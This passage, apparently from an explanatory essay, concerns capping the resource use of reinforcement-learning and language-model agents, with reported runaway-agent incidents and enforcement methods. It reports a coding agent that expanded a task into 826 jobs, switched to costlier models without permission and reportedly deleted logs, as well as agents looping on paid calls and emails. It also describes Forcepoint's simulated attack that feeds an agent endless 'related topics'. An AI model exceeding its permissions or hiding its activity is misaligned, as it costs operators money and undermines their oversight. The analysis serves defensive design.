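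*Who Bears the Burden?* argues that existing methods enforce the shared cost but don't determine which agents should absorb it. Its method, LiRA, learns how to divide the penalty so that the group does better overall. This makes constrained learning similar to the corrective charges described earlier, except that the agents start with a fixed cap.

### An average is not a ceiling

All these methods limit expected cost, so they can allow rare runs that cost far more than the cap. An agent that spends $50 in each of 99 runs and $5,000 in the hundredth averages $99.50 a run, which meets a cap of $100.

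Letting the agent see its remaining budget helps it plan. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget for each constraint to the state, so the agent can use more if it has used little so far and hold back if it has used a lot. However, the paper's proof covers only the expected total use.

A limit that holds on every run has to be enforced outside the agent. The program that releases energy or passes on paid requests keeps a running total and rejects any request that would exceed the limit. This works whatever the agent has learned, as long as every request goes through the program and the program processes requests one at a time. If 3 units remain and four agents each ask for 3 at the same moment, a program that processes the requests simultaneously might approve all four.

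This kind of limit doesn't require the agent to learn anything, so it also works for a language model that gets its goal from a prompt. The disadvantage is that it blocks further use whether or not the agent has prepared for it. An agent trained without the limit may run out of budget halfway through a task, whereas one trained with it may have learned to finish within budget.

### How language-model agents run up bills

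Companies now let language-model agents call other software that charges for each request. In September 2026, Google's security company Mandiant published *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report on attacks and failures involving AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the report describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, resulting in a $50,000 bill. The agent also disrupted business transactions, and no attacker was involved.

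*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a commentary from a company that runs its own agents, gives more detail about the cause. Churchill writes that the agent found a corrupted ledger entry, called a formatting tool that failed, and then kept trying to correct the entry. If this is accurate, the agent had a bounded goal, since correcting one entry would have been enough. It kept consuming resources because it couldn't reach that goal, and a bounded goal only stops an agent that reaches it.

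The second case is an agent that tried to join DN42, a hobbyist network where people practise running the technology behind the internet. Lan Tian (2026), who watched it happen, describes it in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. On 9 May the agent asked the network's administrators to register it so that it could build an index of the network. It also mentioned that its access to Amazon's cloud service would expire the following week. Its operator shut it down after 24 hours and got a bill for $6,531.30. Members of the network had tried to trap the agent before then, which may have added to the cost. The request didn't specify how complete the index had to be, which matters because the network has far more possible addresses than any program could check.

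Agents can also use up resources by replying to one another. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands, and invited twenty researchers to test them for two weeks. The paper lists action loops and uncontrolled resource consumption among the failures. Galileo Research (2026) summarises one of the case studies as two agents caught in a conversation loop. If each agent answers every message it receives, the exchange can continue after both have finished their tasks.

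A simpler loop involved only one agent. Shapira and colleagues told the agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. They fixed this by limiting it to unread emails, so the task could end.

### Loops or a learned appetite?

These incidents seem to result mostly from missing stopping rules. Neither the accounting agent nor the email agent had any apparent use for the extra calls or messages, and nothing in the reports suggests that training had rewarded them for consuming more. Shapira and colleagues also found that their agents rarely used the scheduling tools that let them keep working unprompted. The agents usually asked a human for instructions, even when told to act on their own, which would be odd if they had a general drive to acquire resources.

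A less well documented case only partly fits this explanation. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that a coding agent turned a request to check a user interface into 826 separate tasks, including work on servers and login systems, and switched to more expensive models without permission. If the report is right, the agent expanded its assignment instead of repeating one step, so a simple check for repeated actions might have missed the problem. This doesn't show that the agent valued resources for their own sake.

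A large bill is weak evidence of a runaway agent. Criminals who steal access to AI models have left companies with charges of up to $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). A sudden increase in spending could therefore come from a thief, a loop or an agent doing far more than its operator asked. Large bills also get more publicity, so we can't use reported incidents to estimate how often agents run away.

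### Budgets, call limits and circuit breakers

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, calls the general problem "unbounded consumption". SC Media reports that it moved from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications to sixth in the 2026 list. The category also includes deliberate attacks, such as sending a flood of requests with someone else's key, so its rise can't be attributed to runaway agents alone.

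The security company Forcepoint simulated one of OWASP's scenarios. A research agent instructed to investigate related items looked up a topic in a source that an attacker had filled with endless "related topics". Without the usual limits, it made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent had a budget for calls, a limit on how many levels of follow-up it could pursue, and a circuit breaker, which stops the run when the number of tasks grows too fast. It made one call and spent $0.02.

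The comparison shows that limits can stop this kind of loop, but the ratio of 500 to 1 means little because Forcepoint stopped the unprotected agent at 500 calls to keep the demonstration short. Forcepoint also used a simulated lookup tool and hasn't seen this attack in practice. Stopping after one call saves money, but a useful research agent often needs more than one source. A better test would also measure how many legitimate tasks the limits interrupt.

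Costs can build up over a long session even if every request stays within its limit. OWASP gives an example in which an agent rereads a growing conversation at every turn, so the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rises steadily, the whole conversation costs about $25, or 250 times as much as 100 turns at the original price. So besides limiting each request, the operator needs a budget for each session and another for all sessions together.

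When a limit takes effect matters as much as how high it is. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's activity log records a request within minutes, while its cost appears in the billing data about a day later. The accounting agent spent its $50,000 in less than an hour, so an alert based on billing data would have come too late. The operator needs to count calls and estimate their cost before allowing the next one.

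A setting described as a spending cap may not stop spending. In Tom's Hardware, Morales reports that a Google Cloud customer received an $18,000 bill despite a $7 budget and a $1,400 cap, after an attacker sent 60,000 requests with a key the customer had left public. An operator therefore has to test whether the cap blocks requests.

### When the number is wrong

A cap protects a renewable resource only if whoever sets it knows roughly how much the resource can supply. In the harshest of the main energy reserve conditions, a strict limit of 9 units a round keeps a stock of 30 from falling, because the reserve renews by almost 9.2. If the reserve renews 10% more slowly than the designer believes, the same limit empties it. The stock falls by less than a unit in the first round, and by the seventeenth the reserve can't supply 9 units.

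A limit that depends on the stock is safer. Suppose the reserve never releases more than 30% of what it holds at the start of a round. With the expected renewal rate, it settles at about 31 units and supplies 9.2 a round. With the slower rate, it settles at about 27 and supplies 8.2. The agents get less than they need, but the reserve survives even though the designer overestimated the renewal rate. The designer has to measure the stock every round to use this rule.

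Separate limits for each agent still allow modest needs to add up to too much. The problem is worse when an agent can create new tasks. In the case Cross reports, the 826 tasks cost an average of about $94 each, so a limit of $100 per task would have allowed a total of $82,600, more than the agent reportedly spent. A single limit has to cover the original request and everything that follows from it together.

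A single limit for the group caps total use but doesn't guarantee each agent a share. If four agents can take 9 units a round in total, and units go to whichever agent requests them first, a fast maximiser can take all 9. Fixed shares of 2.25 units prevent this, but an agent that urgently needs 3 units then can't get them, even when another leaves its share unused.

### What a cap leaves in place

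An agent rewarded for every unit it takes still gains by taking as much as the cap allows. Suppose r is 0.917, so the reserve can renew up to 13.75 units a round, and each of four agents may take up to 3.4. Agents that earn a point per unit will take 13.6 in total, and the reserve can settle at about 33 units. Homeostatic agents that need 2.75 each leave it at about 43, as before. Both groups obey the cap, but a sudden loss of 7 units would push the first group's reserve past its point of collapse, while the second group's could survive a loss of 26.

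The designer could lower the cap to 2.75 units, but would then have to know what each agent needs and change the cap whenever those needs changed. A homeostatic agent makes that adjustment itself if it has learned to hold its target. The maximiser also gains from any gap in enforcement, such as a second account or an unmetered supply, so the designer has to find those gaps before the agent does.
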